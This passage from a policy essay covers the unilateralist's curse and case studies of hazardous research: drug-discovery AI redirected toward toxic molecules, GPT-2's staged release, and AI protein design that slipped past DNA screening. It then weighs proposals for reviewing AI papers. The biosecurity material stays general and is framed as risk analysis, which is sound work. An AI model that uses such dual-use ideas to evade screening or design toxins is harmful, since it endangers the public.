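These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 5% however many groups there were. Groups that have read the same papers and know the same people probably share some of their errors, so for ten such groups the chance would be between 5% and 40%.

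Every group in the example wants to do good and none is reckless, but the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the item's value by the most.

The curse also works in reverse if any one person can block something. Giving every reviewer a veto would let fewer dangerous papers through, but it would also block more safe ones. If a safe paper needs the approval of ten reviewers, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting, they will block it about 40% of the time.

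### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should follow a "principle of conformity". Anyone acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting (or blocking). They describe three ways of doing this:

- **Deliberate together.** The groups share their evidence and reasoning, though this may be impossible when the evidence is itself hazardous.
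- **Adjust for the curse.** Each group asks how good the release would be if every other group had judged against it. In one version of their model, where a typical error in judging the value of release is 1 unit, a group should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two groups, and above 1 when there are four.
- **Defer in action.** A group can keep its own opinion but follow a law, an institution or a majority vote. If a vote is impractical, it can act only if it thinks a majority would agree.

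In the example, a majority vote would make a mistaken release much less likely. If the groups err independently, the chance that six or more of the ten wrongly favour release is about three in a million. Shared errors would make that chance much higher.

Deciding who should vote is harder. If only groups that can release the method vote, the result tilts towards release, because groups that thought the method too dangerous to develop are left out. Bostrom and colleagues also consider including everyone who would be affected, but that is hardly possible for an information hazard, because the voters would have to learn about it.

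The main objection is that people who defied their peers have done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with the same access presumably thought it wrong to leak them. Bostrom and colleagues accept that a historical test might not favour their principle. The post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this as a serious concession.

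Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past scholars were too deferential to authority, so the curse may have corrected for that bias. Scientists today win prizes for being original and first, which makes that correction less necessary.

Another reason for caution with dangerous research is that a group that wrongly keeps a method private can usually publish it later, but publication cannot be undone. This argument is weaker when the delay itself causes deaths, as it might with a warning about a virus that is already spreading.

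### Urbina and colleagues' toxic molecules

The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US company, to speak about how people could misuse drug-discovery AI. The company had never considered the question. For the talk, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues set their software to look for toxic molecules instead of medicines. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

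According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the researchers wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program. They decided not to narrow down the list of molecules or test any of them. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist who was not involved, agreed that they should stop once they had shown the threat could exist.

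*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by Ekins about the case, describes several layers of review before publication. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute behind the conference, approved the paper before the team submitted it to a journal. The team withheld details of its method from readers but made them available during peer review. The reviewers and editor then cut more. After five months, the journal accidentally released the paper before telling the team.

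The redactions hid the exact settings and the list of molecules, but the idea remained public. The team's software was similar to open-source programs, so a skilled chemist might have been able to repeat the work from the general description. The redactions also made it harder for critics to check how alarming the results were.

Some critics thought the danger was exaggerated. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist in biodefence, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought it was premature to regulate such software on this evidence. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", since plenty of chemical weapons already exist. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) points out that the experiment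 showed how easily someone could redirect the software, not that the new molecules were toxic.

Because of publication, people who could act on the danger learned about it. The team briefed the White House science office, and Ekins lists a call from the FBI and invitations from several government bodies. But the idea also reached a worldwide audience through outlets such as the BBC and the Washington Post. Ekins himself asks whether the findings should have been published, and recommends weighing benefits and risks before starting such work.

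### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 combined delay with restricted access. In February it announced the model, which could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it released only a small version with the paper, less than a tenth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Before releasing the larger versions publicly, it shared them with some outside researchers so that they could study misuse.

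When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but one outside group found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

Later language models wrote far better than GPT-2, so its release now seems minor. The lack of visible misuse does not show that OpenAI was wrong to wait, because the model may have been too weak to be useful for propaganda, the delay may have helped, or people may have misused it without anyone noticing. OpenAI also had to decide in February without the information it had by November.

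The delay kept most researchers from testing OpenAI's claims about the full model for nine months. It was also only partly effective, because the two Brown University students released their copy before OpenAI released its own.

A staged release works best if problems with a small model give warning of problems with a larger one. This may be true of spam, which is likely to become gradually more convincing. It is less likely for a skill that appears only in the largest version, such as planning a complicated attack, and months of experience with the smaller versions would then be falsely reassuring.

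OpenAI changed its approach with the next model, GPT-3, and at first let people use it only through an online service with a waiting list. This let the company refuse or cut off users, which it cannot do once they have downloaded a model. Ekins recommends similar limits for software that designs molecules.

### Wittmann and colleagues' screening flaw

To guard against biological attack, companies that make DNA to order compare customers' requests with databases of dangerous sequences. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite a dangerous protein so that screening software often failed to recognise it. The team, led from Microsoft, worked entirely on computers and did not make any of the toxic proteins.

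The team warned the makers of screening software and the DNA industry long before it published. They worked together on updates, and the updated tools caught an average of about 97% of the designs that the team judged most likely to work.

The team then published its main findings but withheld the most sensitive data and code, which it gave to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva. Applicants for access have to say who they are, where they work and why they want the material, and a committee of experts decides whether to approve them. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, and approved users sign an agreement on how they will use it. IBBIS can make material public if the danger passes.

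This was a better test of managed access than GPT-2, because defenders had a specific task during the delay. The order of events also fits Millett's advice. He argues that announcing a gap in DNA screening before anyone can fix it would help attackers, and that discoverers should tell those who need to know, such as toolmakers and policymakers. He also advises against turning a weakness found on a computer into a real biological hazard.

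Even with managed access, anyone who read the paper learned that AI could help someone get past the screening, which is an idea hazard. The authors accepted this risk because companies that had not taken part needed to know to update their software. An attacker would still need the right tools and expertise to design a protein, and would not know in advance whether it worked. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) notes that scientists have confirmed only some AI-designed proteins of this kind in the laboratory.

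The arrangement also slows independent checks. A biologist who doubted the 97% figure would have to convince IBBIS's committee before seeing all the data. That delay seems reasonable when the data could help someone evade a safeguard, but the committee has to approve competent critics as well as people who agree with the paper.

The updates did not settle the problem. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues returned to it in July 2026 in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, with co-authors from DNA suppliers and developers of screening software. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (2026) lists other possible safeguards, including limits on who can use protein-design software and records of what they do with it. These would apply before anyone ordered DNA, but they would not affect copies of the software that people had already downloaded.

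### The call not to create mirror bacteria

In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists recommended in *Science* that nobody create mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things have two possible mirror-image forms, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The scientists warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and that the viruses and other organisms that normally limit bacteria might be unable to attack it. A mirror bacterium that escaped could spread widely and kill on an enormous scale.

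Nobody was close to making a mirror organism, and Adamala and colleagues thought it would take at least another decade. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for the work, unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life would be safe. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells themselves and were giving up that research.

Stopping this early was much easier than it would have been later, because no patients depended on mirror bacteria and no laboratory had a finished organism to guard. In the bird flu dispute, by contrast, the viruses already existed by the time advisers discussed the papers. Scientists have also agreed to stop before. Bostrom and colleagues describe how American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) in 1974, until participants in a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following year.

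The unilateralist's curse is still a problem, because one laboratory that disagreed with the warning could go ahead and make mirror bacteria. The warning may also have interested someone who had never heard of them. But a private agreement among 38 scientists could not have bound everyone else who might one day be able to make them, and because that ability was still a long way off, funders and governments had a chance to act first.

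It is less clear what researchers should stop doing. Mirror molecules could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down more slowly, and the 2024 recommendation was not meant to end that work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (2025) warns that a ban on anything that could someday help build mirror bacteria might stifle biochemistry. It calls for a line as clear as the one in human gene editing, which allows changes to an existing person's cells that later generations would not inherit.

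A National Academies document suggests several points at which research could pause. One is before enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane, since a cell needs an enclosure. Another is before making a cell that can reproduce, on the grounds that a single isolated cell is harmless and the danger comes from uncontrolled growth. A third option is to allow mirror bacteria only if they could not survive outside tightly controlled conditions. Each option would permit more research than the one before, but the third would also let someone create the organism and then rely on its built-in limits never failing.

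## Proposals to change how research is reviewed

Scientists warned about mirror bacteria at least a decade before anyone could make them, but AI research rarely gets such early attention. Most proposals to improve its review come from people concerned about other harms, such as surveillance, military use and careless experiments on internet users, but several of their ideas would also help with catastrophic risk. These ideas address five faults in review: it happens late, misses dangerous papers, lacks the right experts, has little power and considers papers one at a time.

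### Checks at several stages

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and universities, made six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). One was that research leaders should ask about consequences when an idea first forms and again later. In a seminar, for example, some colleagues could think of ways to misuse a project while others think of remedies. If they found a serious risk, the team could change direction or bring in an ethicist. Partnership on AI argued that conferences would then rarely need to withhold a paper.

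A funder could make this habit a condition of a grant by paying in instalments and checking the project before each one. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review already holds back a grant until its panel has finished, but its main check comes only at the start. With instalments, the team behind the hypothetical agent paper would have to explain its safeguards again after its software first improved a language model.

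One objection is that writing about consequences takes time. Ten extra hours on each of 20,000 papers would total 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years. Partnership on AI answers that effort should be proportional to a paper's contribution. Researchers reporting a small advance could cite earlier work on the risks their paper shares with the field, and discuss only what their paper adds.

This would avoid a lot of repetition, but it gives authors a reason to play down their contribution, as Partnership on AI acknowledges. The temptation is probably weak at conferences, where authors need to impress reviewers, but it could be stronger inside a company, where a modest description might get a project through internal review faster.

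Repeated checks can also become a formality. Prunkl and colleagues report that Britain's main research funder dropped a compulsory section on impact because it wanted researchers to build impact into the project itself. Informal conversations avoid the paperwork, but a funder can't easily tell whether they took place.

### A short screen for severe harm

Partnership on AI also suggested sorting AI research into risk levels, similar to the biosafety levels used in biology. Its provisional list of warning signs included techniques that make an activity vastly more scalable, radical departures from common designs, and applications that could infringe human rights. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute had proposed stricter publication requirements for papers that peers consider riskier.

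Partnership on AI's list leans towards social harms. The hypothetical protein paper, whose model could design toxins, fits the list only if a reviewer counts protein design as a "contentious domain". A screen for mass harm would need more specific questions. US dual-use policy is a useful example because it specifies the outcomes that trigger review. The table shows three questions a conference might ask.

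| Question | Protein paper | Training paper | Agent paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the work help a small group make a weapon of mass killing? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it include an AI system that can do AI research, or spread to other computers, without a person approving each step? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it cut the cost of training general AI models by more than a quarter? | No | Yes | No |

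These questions would flag all three papers, including the two that current forms tend to miss. The cutoff of a quarter is arbitrary. If training costs halve every year, a reduction of a quarter equals about five months of normal progress.

The review form could also give technical reviewers a separate box to tick for possible mass harm. Ticking it would send the paper to specialists instead of the general ethics reviewers. The NeurIPS form has no such box.

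Any list will be incomplete, so the box should also cover types that aren't listed, and the organisers would have to revise the questions regularly. Authors may also answer "no" out of ignorance or fear. Partnership on AI warns that if a conference judges danger only by the risks authors admit, authors will learn to hide them. A "yes" should therefore lead to a second look without counting against the paper, and someone should check a sample of the "no" answers.

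### Finding 20 papers among 20,000

False alarms are the harder problem. Suppose a conference receives 20,000 submissions, and 20 of them need specialist review. Its screen catches 90% of the 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 18 papers that need specialist review and about 400 that don't, so only about 4% of the flagged papers would need it.

Nobody knows how many papers really need specialists, and the result depends heavily on that number.

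| Papers that need specialists | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 2 | 400 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 18 | 400 | 4% |
| 200 | 180 | 396 | 31% |

In the middle case, the conference has 418 flagged papers. If two people review each paper and each person takes five, the conference needs 168 volunteers. At three hours per review, the work would take about 2,500 hours. About 80% of the volunteers would see no papers that needed a specialist, and after a few years they might assume that every flag was false.

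The load would have a precedent, since reviewers flagged 2.9% of NeurIPS submissions in 2021 for ethical concerns of all kinds, but the new flags would add to the existing ones.

A quick second check would help more than a slightly better screen. Suppose one experienced person spends 15 minutes on each flagged paper, dismisses 90% of the false alarms and keeps 17 of the 18 papers that need specialists. That takes about 105 hours and leaves 57 papers, 30% of which need specialists. Full review of those 57 takes another 342 hours, so the total falls from about 2,500 hours to under 450, but the check misses one paper that the screen had correctly flagged. Without a second check, the screen would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 harmless papers for even half its flags to be right.

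Checking whether the screen caught 90% would also be hard. If it missed two papers, specialists who read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged submissions would have about a 10% chance of finding either one. Planting papers with known dangers would be a better test, but someone would have to write convincing ones without creating new hazards.

### Screening with AI

A language model could read all 20,000 papers in full, which volunteers could not. NeurIPS tried something related in 2024, when it let authors have an AI assistant check their answers to the conference's checklist before they submitted. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for each question, the assistant gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the paper, the author's answer and the conference's guidelines. GPT-4 then suggested improvements and scored the answer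 0, 0.5 or 1. Only the authors saw the results.

Authors submitted 234 papers. In a survey afterwards, over 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and a similar share said they would revise their paper or their answers. But the survey received only 78 responses, and authors who had volunteered for the trial were probably inclined to like the assistant. Of the 52 who described problems, 20 said it was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict.

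Goldberg and colleagues also found that authors could get better scores from the assistant by having AI rewrite their justifications, including with made-up claims. An author could try to hide a danger in the same way, so a screening tool should examine the methods and results instead of relying on the author's account of the risks.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is an old model and the task was to check whether answers fitted the paper, not whether the paper was dangerous. Happe and Cito's more recent use of language models to check their classification of papers on hacking agents is closer to what a conference would need. But those models classified what authors had written about risk, which is easier than noticing a risk the authors left out.

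How much AI could help depends on how a conference combines it with human judgement. Suppose human reviewers and an AI system each catch 90% of the papers that need specialists and wrongly flag 2% of the others, and that they make their mistakes independently:

| Rule | Papers caught (of 20) | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can flag a paper | About 20 | 791 | 2% |
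| Both must flag it | 16 | 8 | 67% |

The second rule looks excellent mainly because it assumes that errors are independent. Both could flag a harmless paper on treating poisoning, and both could miss a danger described in unfamiliar terms. The first rule makes more sense if missing a dangerous paper would be disastrous and a second check that takes little effort can deal with the false alarms.

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that AI-generated manuscripts are arriving faster than human reviewers can evaluate them. If submissions doubled to 40,000 but the number of dangerous papers stayed the same, the original screen would raise about 800 false alarms, and only 2% of the papers it flagged would be dangerous. Jimenez and colleagues also warn that naive use of AI to evaluate papers may reward those that resemble past work. A screening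 tool could similarly recognise only dangers that resemble past ones.

Confidentiality is another difficulty. A conference that used an outside company's model would send that company unpublished and possibly dangerous work. The tool would also produce a list of the most hazardous submissions, which would be valuable to an attacker.

### Boards with the right experts

Screening helps only if someone can judge the papers it flags. In *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), security researchers report that most review boards lack the expertise to advise on technical studies, and that some researchers have no board. Prunkl and colleagues also cite several studies in which institutional review boards reached very different decisions.

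*Privacy Rarely Considered* (2022) proposes a standing board of volunteer experts to advise security researchers while they are still designing a study. The Tor Research Safety Board already does this for people who study the Tor anonymity network. Covering both AI and biology would be even harder than covering all of privacy and security research, which the paper concedes would be a major challenge.

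*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) describes a lighter version, in which a conference or professional body recruits experts whom authors can consult. Authors remain responsible for their work because they may notice problems that no board has raised.

Hantke and colleagues describe two ideas for reviewing security research. One is a single ethics committee for several conferences, with outside experts. The other is "Federated Review Boards", proposed in 2024, which would review studies at an early stage. When Hantke and colleagues interviewed researchers about possible reforms such as the joint committee, they told the researchers to ignore feasibility, so any enthusiasm is weak evidence that people would do the work.

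Sharing reviewers among conferences makes particular sense for rare dangers. If four of a conference's 20 hazardous papers involve biology, that is too few to keep a panel of biosecurity specialists busy, but five such conferences would have 20 hazardous biology papers between them.

For an information hazard, the board would also need a confidential channel and a coordinator who shares the details only with specialists who need them. Partnership on AI suggests that authors could discuss misuse fully for reviewers, then redact parts before publication. That would avoid giving attackers a guide, but readers would not know what the reviewers had considered.

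The main obstacle is finding reviewers. Partnership on AI proposes a database of experts from several fields, but notes that reviewers usually work unpaid and that some experts have no employer to support them. Paying them may cost less than expected. In the example with a second check, full review of 57 papers takes 342 hours, which at $150 an hour would cost about $51,000, or $2.60 per submission.

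Authors could also make up for missing expertise by using what experts have already written. In 2024, Jessica, who worked on studies of NeurIPS impact statements, proposed in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* that authors discuss impacts alongside related work and cite critical research. She argued that authors already know how to review literature and often write that part of the paper early.

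A commenter replied that authors would cite whatever they could find before the deadline, and that critics would rush to write the paper everyone else had to cite. Jessica thought this was too pessimistic, since low-risk papers could still say little. But the commenter also pointed out that new research may have no critical literature to cite. This is a serious limitation for catastrophic risk because the first warning may be the most important one.

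### Committees with a veto

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS and the leading security conferences advise on papers but do not decide whether to accept them. Organisers sometimes publish a paper alongside their objections to it. Prunkl and colleagues describe how SIGCOMM, a networking conference, did this in 2015 with a study that had tested internet censorship through thousands of people's browsers without their consent. A public objection can discourage others from repeating an experiment. If the paper contains an information hazard, however, the objection would help attackers find it.

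In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose giving institutions a veto over harmful uses of research. They are concerned mainly with military AI and abusive surveillance. They argue that ethics rules fail because responsibility is spread over many people, careful institutions lose out to careless ones, and paperwork replaces action.

A simple model illustrates the first problem. If *n* organisations share responsibility and α is the chance that each additional one coordinates with the others, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is:

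enforceable share = α^(*n* − 1) / *n*

With their default values of six organisations and a 95% chance, the share is 13%. Under a veto it rises to 100%, but only because the model sets it to that value. The calculation makes their reasoning clear but provides no evidence that a real veto would work.

Sahoo and colleagues would spread the new powers over existing institutions:

- **Conferences** would have authors fill in a form on foreseeable military uses, the uses they object to and any conditions they want to attach.
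- **Code and model repositories** would display those conditions in machine-readable form, audit users and remove material after violations.
- **Universities** would put restrictions and audit rights into their licences.
- **Funders** would give grants only to institutions with a veto committee.

The sample committee has three researchers, two ethics or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. A veto requires five of the eight votes, and the committee has 30 days to decide. Researchers can appeal, and the committee revisits each veto every year.

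The voting rule is better at letting harmless projects through than at stopping dangerous ones. If each member independently had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a harmless project and a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous one, the committee would block only about one in 2,300 harmless projects, but it would stop only 59% of dangerous ones. Under the same assumptions, if any single member could veto a project, the committee would stop almost every dangerous project but also 57% of harmless ones.

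Critics worry that governments would use vetoes to suppress embarrassing research. Sahoo and colleagues accept that this could happen, but argue that narrow triggers, appeals, public records and time limits would reduce the danger, and that imperfect control is better than none. They also expect reviews to add only 30 to 60 days to projects that take years.

The veto's narrow scope is a bigger problem for catastrophic risk. The veto is supposed to cover the transfer and use of technology but leave researchers free to publish, so it would not help when the publication itself is the hazard. It also applies only to documented risks, not to "speculative or distant possibilities", so it would probably not cover the training and agent papers. Its limits are not entirely clear, because a sample grant condition would have the committee review some work before publication.

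Conditions on use are weaker still. A university can take a company to court for breaking a licence, but a terrorist who has downloaded a model will ignore it. Sahoo and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent, since the number of nuclear-armed states has grown only from five to nine under the treaty, far below some predictions. But inspectors can't count copies of a file the way they count uranium.

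### A regular assessment of the whole field

None of these committees would deal with a danger that builds up over many papers. Partnership on AI's advice to write little about small advances could even make such a danger easier to overlook. The organisation recognises that a minor improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point and would leave such papers to a separate review, but those reviewers would still see one paper at a time.

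Repeating a programme-level assessment every year could provide the missing context. An independent panel would update its estimate of the combined risk and identify the advances that matter most. Conferences would then update their screening questions, for instance by lowering the cutoff from a quarter to a tenth if the panel found that costs were falling dangerously fast. They would also tell the panel how many papers they had flagged, which it could use in the next year's assessment. The panel would have better data if authors also reported the computing power they used, as Partnership on AI recommends.

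Gryphon Scientific's study of gain-of-function research, the precedent in virology, was a single assessment, and its estimate of the chance of a pandemic ranged over a factor of 50. AI also changes quickly, so a yearly report might be out of date within months. The panel could issue an early update whenever costs or capabilities differed substantially from its forecast.

A body that reviews AI research would need some influence over what gets published. Partnership on AI encouraged AI researchers to consider a body like the US biosecurity board that examined the 2011 bird flu papers. That board could only make recommendations, and because it withdrew its objection to those papers, nobody found out whether journals would have followed its advice. It is also an American body, while AI papers come from all over the world.

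### The cost to open science

Some researchers think any of these proposals would do more harm than good. A commenter on Jessica's proposal called institutional ethics requirements "just another layer of counterproductive peer review" and predicted gatekeeping. Partnership on AI has a milder concern that researchers might feel pressure to study only what has clear social benefits, although many of today's benefits came from fundamental research with no obvious use.

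The screening example partly supports this objection. An author who submits five harmless papers a year for five years would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. If a flag meant a long delay or a damaged reputation, a sensible student might avoid protein design or AI agents. That would also deprive defenders of research, since the people who study dangerous methods are often the ones who find protection against them.

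Most of the damage would come from how a conference treated flagged papers, so the conference can reduce it by keeping flags confidential, dismissing false alarms within days and letting authors appeal. Some damage would remain, because researchers can't know in advance how a committee will react. The screen would be hard to defend if the conference delayed 400 harmless papers and then did nothing useful about the 18 that the screen was meant to find.

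### The advantage to large companies

Review could also favour wealthy companies. A large laboratory has lawyers, safety staff and its own biologists to answer a board's questions, while a student may have only a supervisor. If specialists recommend managed access, outsiders lose unrestricted access to the code, but the company that wrote it keeps using it. If conferences become slow or unpredictable, companies can publish on their own websites, while academics still need conference papers to get jobs.

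Companies may also welcome safety review as a respectable reason for commercial secrecy. Partnership on AI suggests that authors could describe their funding in more detail and disclose any changes their employer made to the paper, though it doesn't know how anyone would enforce this.

A free pool of experts would narrow the gap between small teams and companies by giving small teams the kind of advice that companies already have. It would also help if an independent body held restricted files, since the company would no longer decide which critics could see them. But no conference rule can stop a company from keeping its best work private. A strict rule that applied only to submitted papers would mostly restrict academics, who rarely have the money to build the most dangerous systems.

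### Competition with present harms

Someone who cares most about present harms could object that the 2,500 hours in the example would be better spent on papers about predictive policing, or about medical software that works badly for some patients. The harms in those fields have identifiable victims, and reviewers can find evidence of them, whereas most of the time spent checking papers for the risk of mass harm would go to false alarms about events that may never happen.

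Sahoo and colleagues argue that elite institutions dominate debates about AI and exclude people already affected by surveillance and automated weapons. They want those people to have binding votes. A panel of AI researchers and biosecurity specialists who worry about extinction would do little to correct that imbalance.

A focus on catastrophe could also be convenient for companies. Partnership on AI warns that companies might draw attention away from risks in their core business by discussing less awkward ones. For example, a company that sells hiring software might prefer to discuss rogue AI rather than discrimination in hiring.

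The usual reply is that a small chance of killing millions can matter as much as a smaller harm that happens often. This is a reason to give the subject some attention, but it does not establish how much, because the probability may be little more than a guess.

Review for catastrophic risk conflicts less with review for privacy and bias if the two draw on different people. A virologist has no special skill in auditing hiring software, and a discrimination lawyer cannot judge a toxin model. Separate queues and budgets would protect existing work on privacy and bias. Some projects would need both reviews. For example, an agent that breaks into computers can steal medical records today and might help cause a much larger disaster later.

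### Doubts that paper review matters

Other critics think paper review comes too late to be worth improving, since a company may already be using the method by then. *Privacy Rarely Considered* describes first-hand experience of a conference ethics review as highly valuable, but still concludes that such review "effectively comes too late" to prevent harm from the research itself.

Late review can still influence the release of code or a model, and expecting it may make some researchers more careful. But neither effect justifies putting most of the effort into late review instead of earlier checks.

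The commenter who criticised Jessica's proposal also made a more basic complaint, that after thousands of hours of work nobody had shown that impact statements had any effect. The commenter suggested exempting a random half of NeurIPS papers from the requirement and comparing the effects a year later.

A conference could test the short screen by giving it to a random half of its authors when they register a paper, before they have finished writing. The trial could never detect a change in the number of catastrophes, but it could measure intermediate steps, such as whether authors add safeguards, restrict a risky model or ask a specialist for help. If both groups then released the same kinds of code under the same conditions, the conference would have good reason to drop the screen and leave screening to funders and employers.
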